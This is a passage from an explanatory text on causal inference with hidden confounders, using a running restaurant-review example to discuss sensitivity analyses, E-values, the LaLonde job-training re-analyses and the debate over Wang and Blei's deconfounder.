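Recording more variables does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the site records price, location and a hundred other things, and the analyst compares only reviews that agree on all of them. If the word still goes with negative labels, an explanation in which the word has no effect will always fit the data. The hidden factor could be the reviewer's verdict, settled before writing, with negative reviewers using the word more often at whatever rate reproduces the observed counts. This explanation is possible within any group of reviews, so no list of recorded variables rules it out. A balance check doesn't either, because it covers only those variables.

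The word could also make reviews less negative. Suppose it appears in 90% of fast-food reviews and 10% of the others. About 66% of fast-food reviews with the word are negative, compared with 76% of those without it. Among the other reviews, the figures are about 24% and 34%. The word lowers the negative rate by 10 points in both kinds of restaurant, yet the overall rates are still 62% with the word and 38% without it.

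The economist Charles Manski worked out the range of possible effects when the analyst assumes nothing about the hidden confounder. If every review contained the word, the 500 that already have it would keep their 310 negative labels, and the other 500 could have anywhere from 0 to 500 negative labels. The negative share would therefore be between 31% and 81%. If no review contained the word, it would be between 19% and 69%. The effect can be anything from −38 to +62 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

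Limiting the number of values a hidden confounder can take does not narrow the range of possible effects much. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) tries this on 308 observations from a job-training study, where ordinary regression estimates that training raises earnings by about 7%. If the hidden confounder can take three or four values, the possible effects already cover all of Manski's range.

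### When adjusting for more makes things worse

Matching on every recorded variable, in the hope that some will stand in for hidden confounders, can introduce new bias. One of those variables may be a collider, a variable that two others both influence. As with selecting on a collider in the scholarship example, matching on one links variables that are otherwise unrelated, even when the collider precedes the treatment.

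Suppose that half of all reviewers write in detail and half are harsh, and that the two traits are unrelated. Detailed reviewers use "drive-thru" 80% of the time and others 20%. Harsh reviewers leave negative labels 70% of the time and others 30%. The word has no effect and nothing confounds it, so the plain comparison correctly gives zero. Suppose the site then awards a badge to anyone who is detailed or harsh. A badge holder who is not detailed must be harsh, which links the two traits among badge holders. In that group, 52% of reviews with the word are negative, compared with 63% of those without it. Reviewers without a badge show no difference, so matching on the badge gives an estimated average effect of −8 points across all reviews.

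Reviewers receive the badge before they write the review, and it is correlated with both the word and the label. Stuart advises matching on every variable that may be related to both, which would include the badge. The balance check would then show perfect balance on it.

Matching on a variable that affects only the treatment can also do harm. Suppose restaurant type is again a hidden confounder, and the site's app suggests the word "drive-thru" to a random half of reviewers. With the suggestion, 98% of fast-food reviews and 38% of the others contain the word. Without it, the figures are 62% and 2%. The averages are still 80% and 20%, so the plain comparison still gives 24 points. Matching on the suggestion raises the spurious effect to 27.6 points. Among reviewers who saw the suggestion, nearly everyone who reviewed fast food used the word, so 97% of the reviews that lack the word are about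 other restaurants. Matching removes harmless variation in the word's use, so restaurant type accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, advise analysts to err on the side of including possible confounders, but to leave out colliders and anything that comes after the treatment. The advice is sound, but an analyst has to know how the badge came about to follow it, because a badge that creates bias when matched on looks much like a confounder in the data.

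### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Since the data cannot rule out a hidden confounder, analysts use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong one would need to be to change the conclusion. Paul Rosenbaum, who introduced the propensity score with Donald Rubin, devised a version for matched pairs. Suppose two matched examples i and j look alike in the recorded confounders, and let π be each one's true probability of treatment. A number Γ limits how much a hidden factor can separate their odds:

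$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)}{\pi_j/(1-\pi_j)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, treatment is as good as random within pairs. If Γ is 2, one member of a pair may have up to twice the other's odds of treatment. When exactly one member is treated, the chance that it is a given member is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

Suppose matching produces 100 pairs whose labels differ, and in 70 of them the review with the word is the negative one. If the word has no effect, each pair would have had one negative and one positive review anyway, and only which review contains the word could vary. Without a hidden factor, the two reviews are equally likely to contain it. In the worst case, a hidden factor always makes the word more likely to appear in the negative review. The number of pairs in which the negative review contains the word then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 tosses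 of a coin that lands heads with probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

| Γ | Greatest chance that the negative review has the word | Chance of 70 or more such pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

A hidden factor that changes the odds of treatment within pairs by a factor of about 1.6 is therefore enough to remove significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Restaurant type changes them by a factor of 16, since the odds that a review contains the word are 4 to 1 for fast-food restaurants and 1 to 4 for the others.

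The bound is cautious because its worst case is a hidden factor that predicts the label almost perfectly. Suppose instead that the factor differs within every pair. It multiplies the odds that a review contains the word by Λ, and the odds that it is the negative one of the pair by Δ. The word and the negative label fall on the same review if the factor favours that review both times or neither time, which makes the odds

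$$\Gamma = \frac{\Lambda\Delta + 1}{\Lambda + \Delta}$$

A Γ of 1.6 corresponds to a factor that multiplies both odds by about 2.85. The calculation cannot show whether such a factor exists, which depends on the restaurants and reviewers.

More data raises the critical Γ only up to a point. With 1,000 differing pairs, split 700 to 300, it rises from 1.6 to about 2.1. At that split it cannot pass 70/30, or 2.33, however many pairs there are, because a hidden factor of that strength could produce the split without any effect.

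### The E-value

Rosenbaum's bound describes a hidden factor's link to the treatment. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, use its links to both the treatment and the outcome. The simplest case is a yes-or-no factor that is a times as common among treated examples as among untreated ones and multiplies the risk of the outcome by r. If the treatment has no effect and a share p of the treated have the factor, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

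$$\frac{1 + p\,(r-1)}{1 + \frac{p}{a}\,(r-1)}$$

This ratio is largest when every treated example has the factor, so that p is 1. It then becomes

$$\frac{a\,r}{a + r - 1}$$

Ding and VanderWeele proved that hidden confounding can't inflate a risk ratio by more than this, however many hidden confounders there are, however many values they take, and even if they change the treatment's effect. In the general case, a is the largest ratio between the two groups in how common any value of the hidden confounders is, and r is the largest ratio between the risks at any two values.

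To explain away an observed ratio RR, the bound must be at least RR. Setting a equal to r and solving gives the smallest strength that will do if both links are equally strong:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

VanderWeele and Ding later named this number the E-value. In the reviews the ratio is 62/38, or 1.63, so the E-value is 2.65. A hidden confounder could explain the whole gap if it were 2.65 times as common among reviews with the word as among reviews without it and multiplied the risk of a negative label by 2.65. If one of these numbers were lower, the other would have to be higher to explain the gap.

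We can check this because we know the real confounder. Fast food is four times as common among reviews with the word (80% against 20%), and it multiplies the risk of a negative label by 2.33 (70% against 30%). The bound is 4 × 2.33 / (4 + 2.33 − 1) = 1.75, which is more than the observed risk ratio of 1.63. A confounder this strong could therefore explain the association, and in the no-effect world it does. The actual inflation is a little less than the bound because only 80% of the reviews with the word are of fast food.

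The bound is always smaller than either of the two ratios that go into it, so both must exceed the observed ratio for a hidden confounder to explain the whole association. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used an early form of this argument in the debate over smoking. If smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden cause behind the whole association would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The E-value for a ratio of nine is 17.5, and it is hard to think of an overlooked trait so closely tied to both smoking and cancer. A much weaker confounder could explain a ratio of 1.63.

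Accounting for sampling error lowers the threshold further. The 95% confidence interval for the reviews runs from 1.43 to 1.86, and the E-value for the lower end is 2.2. Many analyses report odds ratios instead of risk ratios, and using those in the E-value formula can exaggerate robustness. The odds ratio for the word is 2.66, which would give an E-value of 4.8. For outcomes that affect at least 15% of cases, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first, which here gives 1.63, the correct risk ratio.

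Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that the title of their paper, *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, needs a qualification. We can calculate how strong a hidden confounder must at least be to explain away a result without making assumptions, but concluding that no confounder is that strong is an assumption. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, therefore decline to give a cut-off for a large E-value, and advise comparing it with how strongly the measured variables are associated with the outcome. They also warn that several hidden confounders acting together can explain away a result even when its E-value is large.

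Many researchers leave out this judgement. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values, of which only 34 named a specific variable that might have confounded the result. Another 33 gave the E-value only for the estimate, not for the confidence interval. Among the articles that judged confounding unlikely to matter, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the interval, which means the interval already included no effect. Of 69 articles from the same journals that did not report E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

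### Benchmarks from recorded variables

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, in a 2020 paper on regression, measure a hidden confounder by how much variation it accounts for. One figure is the share of the remaining variation in treatment that U explains once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded confounders. The other is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains after adjustment for those confounders and the treatment. The bias then follows exactly:

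$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_{Y \sim U \mid T, C}\; R^2_{T \sim U \mid C}}{1 - R^2_{T \sim U \mid C}}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\text{sd}(Y \text{ left over from } T, C)}{\text{sd}(T \text{ left over from } C)}$$

In the reviews, restaurant type explains 36% of the variation in the word's use and 11% of the variation in labels that the word does not explain. The square root in the bias formula is 0.247 and the ratio of standard deviations is 0.97, so the bias is 0.24, which is the whole gap. The robustness value, 22% here, is the share a confounder would have to explain of each to bring the estimate to zero.

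Few people know whether 22% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden confounder with recorded ones. An analyst who has recorded the average price of a meal can work out how much of the word's use and of the label is explained by price, then calculate what the estimate would be if the hidden confounder were as strong as price, or two or three times as strong. Someone who knows restaurants may well be able to judge whether anything matters three times as much as price.

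The comparison is only as informative as the recorded variables. If the site had recorded only the day of the week, which is unrelated to both the word and the label, a hidden confounder with any multiple of its strength would leave the estimate unchanged, so the spurious 24 points would appear completely robust.

### What happened when researchers could check the answer

Observational data rarely come with a correct answer to compare estimates against. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde got one from a randomised experiment. The National Supported Work programme had given job training to a randomly chosen group of disadvantaged people in the United States, so the experiment showed how the training affected their earnings. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with ordinary people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics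 (PSID), and tried to recover the same answer with the statistical methods of the day.

In the experiment, the programme raised yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. The men in the two comparison surveys, the CPS and the PSID, were about nine or ten years older than the trained men, far more likely to be married, and had earned between four and six times as much before the programme. Afterwards, the trained men earned $8,870 less than the men in the CPS and $15,578 less than those in the PSID. Regression narrowed these gaps, but the estimates varied widely and were often negative, and tests of model fit would not have led an analyst to the right model.

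LaLonde did not use propensity scores, which were then new. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba applied them to the 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They reported that propensity score methods produced estimates close to that figure, which greatly improved the reputation of matching.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes how Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd re-analysed three versions of the data in 2005 and concluded that Dehejia and Wahba's estimates partly reflected bias. To measure the bias directly, they treated the experiment's control group as if it had received training and compared it with matched survey members. Nobody in the control group had been trained, so any gap that remained after matching had to be bias.

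*LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyses both groups of men with eleven methods. The table shows the estimated effect of training, in dollars a year. The column for matching on the variables themselves uses the five nearest neighbours and corrects for remaining differences.

| Trained men | Compared with | Experiment | No adjustment | Matching on the variables | Matching on the propensity score |
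|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's | CPS | 1,794 | −8,498 | 1,729 | 1,226 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | PSID | 1,794 | −15,205 | 2,255 | −1,563 |
| LaLonde's | CPS | 886 | −8,870 | −290 | −922 |
| LaLonde's | PSID | 886 | −15,578 | −1,123 | −4,260 |

Matching removed most of the bias in every row. For LaLonde's men compared with the CPS, propensity score matching cut the error from about $9,800 to $1,800. But the estimate still had the wrong sign, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the training did harm.

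Poor overlap caused part of the trouble, since few men in the surveys resembled the trained men. Imbens and Xu therefore dropped people without good counterparts and ran the methods again. For Dehejia and Wahba's men compared with the CPS, the eleven estimates now lay between $1,398 and $2,138, around an experimental effect of $1,911 for those who remained. For LaLonde's men compared with the CPS, they lay between −$330 and −$604, while the experiment gave $802. The methods agreed closely in both cases, but in the second they were all wrong. When several methods adjust for the same recorded variables, we can infer from their agreement that the adjustment has worked, but they could agree just as closely if an unrecorded variable had biased them all.

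When Imbens and Xu left out two confounders, 1974 earnings and employment, the estimates for Dehejia and Wahba's men compared with the CPS fell to between $817 and $1,377, although the experimental effect in that trimmed sample was $1,917. An analyst without those two columns would have seen similar estimates across methods and no sign of a problem.

Placebo tests can sometimes reveal a hidden confounder. Imbens and Xu used the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it could have had any effect. With the CPS comparison group and good overlap, the estimates ranged from −$1,689 to −$1,231, so the trained men were already earning less than men who matched them on the remaining variables. This makes unconfoundedness hard to believe, although it doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because those also adjust for 1975 earnings. The local labour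 market is one plausible hidden confounder. Young and Dillon note that James Heckman and colleagues found in the late 1990s that credible estimates needed comparison groups from nearby places as well as detailed earnings histories.

Imbens and Xu got more believable estimates from a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts because they knew how the treatment, winning a prize, came about. Winning was mostly a matter of chance, though some people bought more tickets and not everyone answered the survey. The researchers also had six years of earlier earnings. The best methods found placebo effects close to zero and estimated that winning a large prize lowered earnings by as much as $8,000 a year.

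### A biased estimate that looked robust

Young and Dillon ran a modern version of LaLonde's test with much better overlap. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers. Over the same two weeks, users in a second sample could choose to turn it on, and 4.5% of those computers had it. The researchers tried to recover the experimental results from the second sample, using data on how heavily people used each computer, its specifications and its manufacturer.

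Young and Dillon tested five methods: regression, separate outcome models, weighting, propensity score matching and a doubly robust estimator. For a general measure of performance, all five succeeded after they dropped computers with extreme propensity scores. For the measure that the feature was meant to change, all five failed. The best estimate, hardly better than making no adjustment, was that the feature lowered the probability of the outcome by 54%, while the experiment showed 43%. Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder that matters only for this outcome. Among computers with the feature, their best model using the recorded variables predicted the outcome little better than guessing.

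They then ran a sensitivity analysis, as they would have without an experiment to check against, assuming a moderate correlation between the hidden confounder's two effects. For the general measure, a hidden confounder that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could have wiped out the estimate. The most influential recorded variable, total use of the computer, explained about that much. For the targeted measure, the confounder would have had to explain 74.8%. The analysis therefore made the general measure's estimate look fragile even though it was right, while the targeted measure's estimate, which was wrong by 11 points, looked almost impossible to overturn.

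These thresholds measure how far an estimate is from zero. The feature changed the general measure by only 0.03 standard deviations, so a very weak confounder could cancel that change. It changed the targeted measure by 3.6 standard deviations. No plausible confounder could cancel a change that large, but a moderate one could still exaggerate it. Benchmarking did not help, because a confounder as strong as total use would have moved the estimate by about one point, much less than the true error.

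In the job-training data, the same kind of analysis happened to separate the accurate estimates from the inaccurate ones. Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the benchmark for a hidden confounder's strength. With good overlap and the CPS comparison group, where the estimates were close to the truth, the effect stayed positive even with a confounder three times as strong as 1975 earnings. With the PSID comparison group, where the estimates were far off, a confounder no stronger than 1975 earnings made the effect negative. Sensitivity analysis is therefore useful for deciding whether an effect exists. If the size of the effect matters, the analyst should also ask how strong a confounder would have to be to move the estimate to the value that would change the decision, such as the cost of the treatment.

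### Asking the people who decided

None of these calculations identifies the hidden confounder. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, May 2026) tries to identify it by asking whoever chose the treatment. The paper begins with mechanical ventilation in intensive care. The researchers used three large databases of patient records and adjusted for age, sex, physiological signals and a standard severity score, but ventilation still appeared to raise the death rate among the patients who received it. Doctors would reject that finding, since they ventilate patients who are struggling to breathe, and the researchers take it as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding.

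A hidden factor can affect a doctor's decision to ventilate a patient only if the doctor knows about it. Doctors may find it hard to list every unrecorded factor that influences both ventilation and death. It is easier for them to compare two patients with similar records and explain why only one was ventilated. If both patients have the same severity score, the score can't explain the difference in treatment, so the doctor has to give another reason.

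Any difference that matching leaves within a pair is a clue to a hidden confounder. In the reviews without the restaurant-type column, 64 of every 100 random pairs consist of a fast-food review with the word and a review of another kind of restaurant without it. Only 4 are the reverse. Someone who read both reviews in each pair would soon notice the pattern.

Plečko and colleagues prove that the treated patient in a matched pair tends to have higher values of the hidden factors, provided that each factor makes treatment more likely and the factors tend to occur together. Pairs in which the treated patient looks healthier on every recorded measure should reveal even more, because the recorded measures are even less likely to explain the treatment. This holds only if the hidden factors are not too closely related to the recorded ones. In a simulation based on real patient records, with ten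 hidden conditions, pairs matched on the recorded variables did best and random pairs did worst.

The researchers tested the method on real decisions but have not yet tried it on doctors. Clinical notes stood in for what the doctors knew, and a language model based on BERT stood in for their explanations. For 2,000 pairs of patients matched on the propensity score, the researchers listed the medical terms that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes. They deleted each term in turn and recorded it as a candidate if the model's predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. Of the 20 terms that came up most often, they judged 17 clinically plausible, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and shortness of breath.

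Adjusting for the plausible factors as well did not solve the problem. The apparent harm from ventilation fell slightly when the researchers added lung conditions and signs of infection, then rose again when they added bleeding, injuries and heart conditions. None of the changes was statistically significant. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too incomplete, since even a highly relevant condition is recorded for only a minority of patients. The procedure also doesn't check whether the factors that predict ventilation affect survival, and some may not.

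Doctors might remember confounders that are missing from the notes. But some decisions rest on impressions that a doctor can't put into words, and the method can't uncover those. Even when a doctor names a factor, the analyst can adjust for it only after somebody has measured it in every patient, treated and untreated.

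## Can a latent-variable model recover the hidden confounder?

The analyst in the last section had one word and one label per review, and no way to tell a real effect from a spurious one. But reviews contain many words, and the type of restaurant influences a lot of them. Suppose half of all reviews are of fast-food restaurants, and "drive-thru" and "combo" each appear in 80% of those reviews and 20% of the others, independently within each type. If the two words were also independent across all reviews, 25% of reviews would contain both. Instead, 34% do (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). The excess comes from the restaurant type, which is the hidden confounder, and an analyst can detect it without any labels.

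Two well-known methods try to build a stand-in for the hidden confounder from traces like this. Both use a latent variable, an unobserved variable that is assumed in the model and then inferred.

### Inferring a confounder from many treatments

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proposed the deconfounder, a method for problems with many treatments at once. In the paper's main example, the treatments are the actors in a film's cast and the outcome is the film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films hire particular actors and also tend to earn more than comedies. Wang and Blei suggest that the words in a text could be treatments too.

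The method starts with a factor model, which explains why treatments occur together by assuming that they are independent once we know a latent variable z:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_m) = \int p(z)\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(a_j \mid z)\,dz$$

z could sort the reviews into two groups. If the site tracks three words like "drive-thru", only one two-group model fits how often they occur together, though the groups' names can be swapped. That model has two equal groups with word rates of 80% and 20%, so the groups match the restaurant types, which nobody recorded. The analyst checks the fit by hiding some treatments and comparing the model's predictions with the real values. Wang and Blei compute a score for which 0.5 is ideal and accept any model that scores above 0.1, a threshold they call subjective.

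The model then infers z for each example from its treatments. A review with two of the three words, for instance, has an 80% chance of belonging to the fast-food group. Wang and Blei call the inferred value the substitute confounder. The analyst adjusts for it as if it were recorded data, usually by regressing the outcome on the treatments and the substitute.

The argument for doing this is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the factor model fits, but z does not capture some hidden variable that affects both the outcome and at least two of the treatments. Those treatments would then still be associated among examples with the same z, so the factor model would not fit. The proof does not cover confounders that affect only one treatment, so Wang and Blei have to assume that none of these is hidden. They consider this plausible when there are many treatments. For example, a famous director can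 draw on a circle of capable actors, and a large dataset will probably include several of them, so the director would affect more than one treatment.

The researchers tested the method on survey data from 9,708 people, with marital status and exposure to smoking as the treatments and simulated medical expenses as the outcome. The hidden confounder was the age at which people last smoked. The first factor model failed its check, with a score of 0.03, and a more flexible one passed with 0.12. The best version of the method cut the total squared bias from 0.24 to 0.12, while adjusting for the real confounder cut it to 0.05. The method's estimates became noisier, so its total error fell less, from 0.24 to 0.18.

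### Two coins and an exclusive-or

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) objected in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* that no one can tell from the observed data alone whether unconfoundedness holds. In 2020 they gave a counterexample to the proof in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*.

In the example, there are two words, and each appears in half of the reviews, independently of the other. Neither word has any effect, so changing the words in a review wouldn't change its label. Yet the labels match the exclusive-or of the two words, so a review is labeled 1 if it contains exactly one of them and 0 otherwise.

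| First word | Second word | Label, whatever the words | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Positive | 25% |
| Absent | Present | Negative | 25% |
| Present | Absent | Negative | 25% |
| Present | Present | Positive | 25% |

Half of the reviews are negative whether or not they contain the first word, and the same is true of the second, so neither word is associated with the label on its own. The words are also independent of each other, so a factor model fits perfectly even if its z is a coin flip unrelated to the reviews. After adjusting for that z, the analyst would still find that adding the second word to a review with the first always turns a negative label into a positive one, although the true effect is zero.

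The proof fails here because it infers joint independence from separate independences. Even if the treatments are independent of one another and each is independent of the potential outcome, together they may still determine that outcome. Real data will seldom look like an exclusive-or, but the proof was supposed to cover every dataset that met its assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues also give a version in which the two treatments do share a confounder, z is exactly that confounder, and adjustment still fails.

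Imai and Jiang's earlier comment, *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), raised the more practical problem that one treatment may affect another. In their example, a studio casts Sean Connery as James Bond and then chooses Bernard Lee to play M because of it. A factor model that makes the two choices independent has to absorb part of the first choice's effect. The same problem arises with words, since a writer who has just typed "soggy" is more likely to type "fries". Wang and Blei advise against using the method when treatments affect one another.

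### The assumptions of 2020

In their reply to the first comment, Wang and Blei defended the premise and stressed that their theorems already required the treatments to determine the substitute confounder exactly, a condition they call pinpointing. It holds in the limit as the number of treatments grows and the dimension of z stays fixed. For example, if a fast-food review contains about 80 of 100 words like "drive-thru" and any other review about 20, each give or take 4, the words leave practically no doubt about the type of restaurant.

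Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, then restated the theory with two assumptions, the first of which builds on a suggestion by Imai and Jiang:

1. There is a variable U that makes all the treatments independent of one another, contains no more information than it needs to do so, and does not fix the value of any treatment. Adjusting for U and the recorded covariates gives unconfoundedness for all the treatments jointly.
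2. A single function of the treatments determines every variable that separates them in this way.

The first assumption implies that at least one such variable removes the confounding, and the second implies that there is only one such variable, so the variable that the factor model finds must remove the confounding. The exclusive-or example violates the first assumption because no variable that merely separates the words makes them jointly unrelated to the potential outcome. It violates the second because the two words do not determine an unrelated coin flip.

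Ogburn and colleagues accepted in April 2020 that these assumptions are sufficient, calling the resulting claim "unsurprising and uncontroversial", but they raised a new objection. The back-door formula requires that every value of the confounder can occur with each set of treatments, but if the treatments determine the confounder, only one value can. The expected outcome given treatments a and any other value of the confounder is then undefined, like the average outcome among people for whom A is 1 and A² is 10. The theorems that were supposed to use unconfoundedness therefore fail even though it holds. Imai and Jiang had made a similar point about overlap in 2019.

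Both sides agree that a pinpointed confounder is one we have effectively observed, but they disagree about how often such confounders occur. Ogburn and colleagues think the pinpointing condition excludes nearly everything researchers normally mean by confounding, because an ordinary confounder still gives us information about the outcome after we know the treatments. They do expect the approach to work in genetics, where shared ancestry affects a person's whole genome as well as the trait under study. Wang and Blei answer that having many treatments makes the hidden confounder visible, and that researchers should still try to measure confounders.

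### Why finding the confounder is not enough

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved a more general limit. Even if the factor model is exactly right about how common each value of the hidden confounder is and how it relates to the treatments, the treatments' effects are not identified if we assume nothing about the form of the relation between the outcome, the confounder and the treatments. The exception is where there was no confounding.

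The proof covers two situations, and the reviews can illustrate both. In the first example, the site tracks three words, none of which has any effect. The middle column of this table comes from the factor model, and the last column comes from the labels.

| Tracked words in the review | Chance that it is about fast food | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 30.6% |
| One | 20% | 38% |
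| Two | 80% | 62% |
| Three | 98.5% | 69.4% |

Among 100 reviews that contain the same two words, about 80 are about fast food and 62 are negative, but the data don't show how many of the negative reviews are about fast food. That number could be anything from 42, if all the other reviews are negative, to 62, if none are. The back-door formula averages the negative rates of the two groups with equal weight, because half of all reviews are about fast food. With 42 it gives 0.5 × 42/80 + 0.5 × 20/20, or 76%, and with 62 it gives 39%. The right answer is 50%, which corresponds to 56, but every number from 42 to 62 fits the observed data equally well. The factor model still narrows the range of possible answers, which would be 5% to 97% without it.

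Using more words removes the doubt about the restaurant type but creates the overlap problem. With 100 words, reviews that contain about 80 of them are nearly all about fast food, and 70% of these reviews are negative. The formula also requires the negative rate for other restaurants whose reviews contain those words, and there are no such reviews. If that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the answer could be from 35% to 85%. The range has widened from 37 points to 50, even though the analyst now knows every restaurant's type.

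D'Amour also simulated 15,000 examples with binary variables and estimated an effect by maximum likelihood, adding a very weak penalty that favoured one kind of solution. The penalty determined where the estimate fell within the possible range. Flexible models such as neural networks always involve such choices, so in this setting their estimates may depend mainly on tuning.

### What an assumption about the outcome can buy

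Stronger assumptions about the outcome can give a single answer. Imai and Jiang consider a model in which the treatments and the confounder each add a fixed amount to the outcome. The treatment effects are then identified as long as the expected value of the confounder, given the treatments, is not a linear function of them.

The table of three words meets this condition. As the number of words goes from zero to three, the chance of fast food rises by about 18, then 60, then 18 points, and the negative rate rises by about 7, then 24, then 7 points. The rise in the negative rate is always 0.4 times the rise in the chance of fast food, so if each word itself adds the same amount to the negative rate, that amount must be zero, and the analyst gets the right answer.

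However, the answer depends on the assumption that the words' own effects are additive. The labels would look exactly the same if there were no confounder and the words reinforced one another, so that the second word mattered more than the first or third. D'Amour points out that, in general, the part of a parametric assumption that decides the answer here cannot be checked against the data.

### Plain regression does the same job

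The assumptions that rescue the deconfounder also make it unnecessary, according to Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. They start with the simplest case, in which the treatments depend linearly on the hidden confounders and the outcome depends linearly on both. An ordinary regression of the outcome on all the treatments, ignoring the confounders, has a bias that settles on

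$$(\theta^\top\theta + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\theta^\top\gamma$$

as the number of examples grows. Here θ holds the confounders' effects on the treatments, γ holds their effects on the outcome, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each treatment.

Suppose there is one confounder Z with a variance of 1, and all the coefficients and σ² equal 1. Each of the m treatments is Z plus its own noise, and the outcome contains Z plus the treatments' real effects. The best estimate of Z from the treatments is their sum divided by m + 1. A regression that leaves out Z in effect uses this estimate in its place, which adds 1/(m + 1) to each treatment's coefficient. The bias is 0.5 with one treatment, 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99.

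The regression has therefore adjusted for the hidden confounder by itself. The deconfounder's substitute in this model is also a weighted sum of the treatments, so adding it to the regression adds no information. The regression then has no unique solution, because infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit equally well. Wang and Blei's applications avoid this by penalising large coefficients or by adding random variation to the substitute. Grimmer and colleagues prove that both versions approach the right answer as treatments are added, but only because both contain the plain regression. Grimmer and colleagues also show that, when confounding is nonlinear, a sufficiently flexible regression on the treatments approaches the same answer as any version of the deconfounder that works.

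Another version keeps the substitute but includes only the treatments of interest in the regression, as geneticists often do. It needs further assumptions about the effects of the treatments it leaves out. In a simulation where every true effect was 10, this version's typical error stayed at 10 whether there were three treatments or 200. The plain regression's error fell from 0.33 to 0.011, almost as low as if the confounder had been recorded.

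All of this requires every confounder to keep influencing new treatments as they are added, so that the sum of its squared effects on them grows without bound. D'Amour gives a linear example in which the confounder's influence on each treatment weakens as treatments are added, and the ambiguity never shrinks relative to the treatment effects. The data in that example could not distinguish the true effects from effects of the opposite sign or nearly twice the size.

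Adding treatments removes the bias from each separate effect but leaves it in the effect of changing them all. In the reviews, a linear regression of the label on the tracked words gives "drive-thru" a spurious effect of 24 points if it is the only word, 14 points with three words, 5.7 with ten and 0.7 with 100. The other words have spurious effects of the same size. A fast-food review typically contains 60 more of the 100 words than another review does, and 60 effects of 0.66 points add up to the full 40-point gap between the two kinds of restaurant. Likewise, in the formula above, the total bias from raising all m treatments by one is m/(m + 1), which approaches 1 as m grows.

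This matters for a text classifier, which is in effect a plain regression on words. With 100 words, it identifies the restaurant type almost perfectly and is about 70% accurate, compared with 62% for "drive-thru" alone. If the two kinds of restaurant then swap negative rates, its accuracy falls to 30%, even though no single word has much weight.

### Stan Lee's cameos

Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the papers on the deconfounder and found that neither it nor plain regression reliably beat the other. In one design with two medical treatments, the original procedure's typical error was more than five times that of plain regression, because the substitute confounder was nearly a copy of the treatments, which made the estimates unstable. In the genetic simulations, the largest improvement Wang and Blei had reported was 3%. Grimmer and colleagues also found that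 passing the predictive check did not reliably indicate whether the method would work.

They then returned to the data on 901 actors and 2,828 films, where Wang and Blei had found some encouraging signs. The casts whose estimated value the method reduced most included those of the X-Men and Avengers films. That makes sense, because belonging to a successful series, which the data did not include, affects both casting and revenue. The method also predicted the revenue of held-out non-English films better than ordinary regression did.

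But the estimated effects were not believable. The largest was for Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, who appears in Marvel films for a total of about 200 seconds. According to the model, a cameo by Lee multiplied a film's revenue by 9.3, which amounts to $15.5 billion over all the films. Plain regression gave almost the same figure. When Grimmer and colleagues fitted the factor model again, the largest effect was for Courteney Cox, with an estimated multiplier of 15.

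The film's budget is a likely explanation. It pays for stars and reflects what the studio expects to earn, so it affects many casting decisions as well as revenue. The factor model should therefore have captured it. When Grimmer and colleagues adjusted for the recorded budget, Lee dropped out of the top five and most of the largest estimates fell to about four, which they think is probably still too high. A film's cast is small, so it gives the model limited information about the factors that influenced casting.

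### The causal effect variational autoencoder

Many problems have only one treatment but several imperfect measurements of the confounder, called proxies. A site without a column for restaurant type might still record the price of a meal and whether there is a children's menu. In 2017 Christos Louizos and colleagues proposed the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) for such cases. They used neural networks in the hope of making few assumptions about how the variables are related.

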